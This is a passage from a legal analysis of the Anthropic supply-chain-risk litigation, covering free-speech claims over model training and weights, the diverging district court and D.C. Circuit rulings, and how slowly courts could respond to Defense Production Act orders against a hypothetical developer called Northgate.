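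The free-speech claim is weakest when the government wants only different contract terms. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing to sell on certain terms is not speech, even when the company explains its principles. Requiring a custom model might be different because of *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites with messages she opposed. The essay raises that comparison without deciding whether it would succeed, and notes that Anthropic's complaint made no such claim.

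The government could answer with *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). The law in that case gave military recruiters the same access to law schools as other employers. The Court held that the law regulated conduct, not speech, and that nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for the schools'. Few people would take the output of a classified targeting model as Anthropic's opinion either. A developer would have a better claim if the government wanted it to change a public chatbot's answers about politics.

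An order not to publish a model's weights would raise a separate problem, because courts are especially hostile to orders that block speech in advance. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects the source code of computer programs, partly because programmers use code to exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to weights because nobody can read them as a statement, although researchers do learn from them.

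A developer would also have to be careful about stressing that its own values shape its model, because that makes it easier for the government to call the model unreliable. The D.C. Circuit majority treated the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as support for the Pentagon's fear that the model might not perform as needed.

### What the Anthropic judges decided

No court has yet ruled on whether training is protected expression. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27 on a different ground, that the government had retaliated against the company for criticizing it in public. The D.C. Circuit rejected a retaliation claim four weeks later.

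The two courts agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the government had seriously harmed the company, but they disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin relied on Hegseth's attacks on the company's rhetoric and on a Pentagon memorandum that cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press." She also noted that Anthropic had kept its usage limits for two years without the Pentagon treating them as a security risk.

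Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because Hegseth had threatened to use the Act, the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the designation, and the White House had later held talks about using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. In her view, the government's security justification failed even under deferential review.

Judge Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, drew the opposite inference from the timing. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and it acted only after Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" clause. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," Katsas wrote. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorize the exclusion, so she did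 not address the First Amendment.

The judges disagreed partly because they were reviewing different measures. Lin considered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's instruction that contractors end all business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit considered only the company's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which is easier to justify as a response to a failed negotiation.

On Katsas's reasoning, an order under the Act that followed a refusal to sell would probably not count as retaliation, since the refusal would explain the order. But his opinion rests on the government's freedom to stop dealing with a supplier it distrusts, which doesn't imply that it may force a supplier to keep dealing with it. Lin also held that the extra latitude the government has over speech as a contracting party doesn't apply when it acts as a sovereign. A compulsory order is a sovereign act, so that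 holding could help a developer whose executives had criticized the administration just before the order.

The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential than Lin on national security. At the argument in May, two judges questioned whether a court could second-guess the Secretary, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In September the majority concluded that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing military functions (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin had found no articulable basis for a similar fear. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on security, but quoted the Supreme Court's warning that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role."

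Neither case is necessarily over. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on October 13, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal.

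The law behind the D.C. Circuit case sends challenges directly to that court, but the Defense Production Act has no similar clause. A developer based in San Francisco could normally sue in the Northern District of California, unless the government had already sued it elsewhere.

### What a court could not undo

Anthropic filed its California lawsuit on March 9 and won a preliminary injunction 17 days later. The final ruling came on day 171 of the case. In 1952, the steel companies got a Supreme Court decision faster, 55 days after Truman's seizure order. Either pace could be too slow, depending on what the President orders.

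The table applies Anthropic's timetable to Northgate. It assumes that Northgate sues the day an order takes effect and that the two pause orders arrive on the first day of the 90-day training run in the earlier example.

| Order | If a judge suspends it on day 17 | If no judge acts before day 171 |
|---|---|---|
| Give up 60,000 of 100,000 chips for 90 days | The run finishes about 10 days late | The run finishes 54 days late |
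| Stop the run for 90 days | The run finishes 17 days late | The run finishes 90 days late |
| Supply the existing model without usage limits | The judge can end the access, but not reverse what the military has done with it | The same, after more than five months of use |
| Retrain the model without safeguards | Northgate has probably delivered nothing yet | The government may already have the new model |
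| Hand over a copy of the weights | The government has the file | The government may have made more copies or shared them with contractors |

A court would have the most time to rule on an order to retrain a model, because the developer has to do the work before the government gets anything. It would have the least time to rule on an order to hand over a copy of the weights, so Northgate would need a restraining order before the delivery date. The judge might also limit the damage with a compromise, such as having a neutral custodian hold the encrypted weights until the court ruled.

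Lifting a pause is easier than recalling a copy, but the developer cannot get the lost time back. Northgate would also struggle to recover money for that time. The Administrative Procedure Act does not allow damages, and another federal law bars most negligence claims against the government when officials carefully carry out a regulation, even if the regulation is invalid. Northgate might win and still receive no money unless the order amounted to a taking of property. If the order expired before the judgment, a court might still decide the case because another order could follow, but the ruling would help only with future orders.

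In April, the D.C. Circuit accepted that losses a company can never recover count as irreparable harm, yet it refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during an active conflict. A developer asking a court to suspend a wartime order to supply an existing service could easily lose on the same grounds. If the order was for its model weights, the developer could argue that much more than money was at stake, because one leak could permanently destroy their secrecy.

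Interim relief can also permanently harm the government's side. Suppose the President orders Northgate to hold back a model that can attack power grids, and a judge suspends the order because the Act probably does not authorize it. If Northgate then publishes the weights, the government cannot recall them, even if it wins on appeal. The judge might avoid that by letting Northgate continue to train the model and test it internally, but not release it, while the case is pending.
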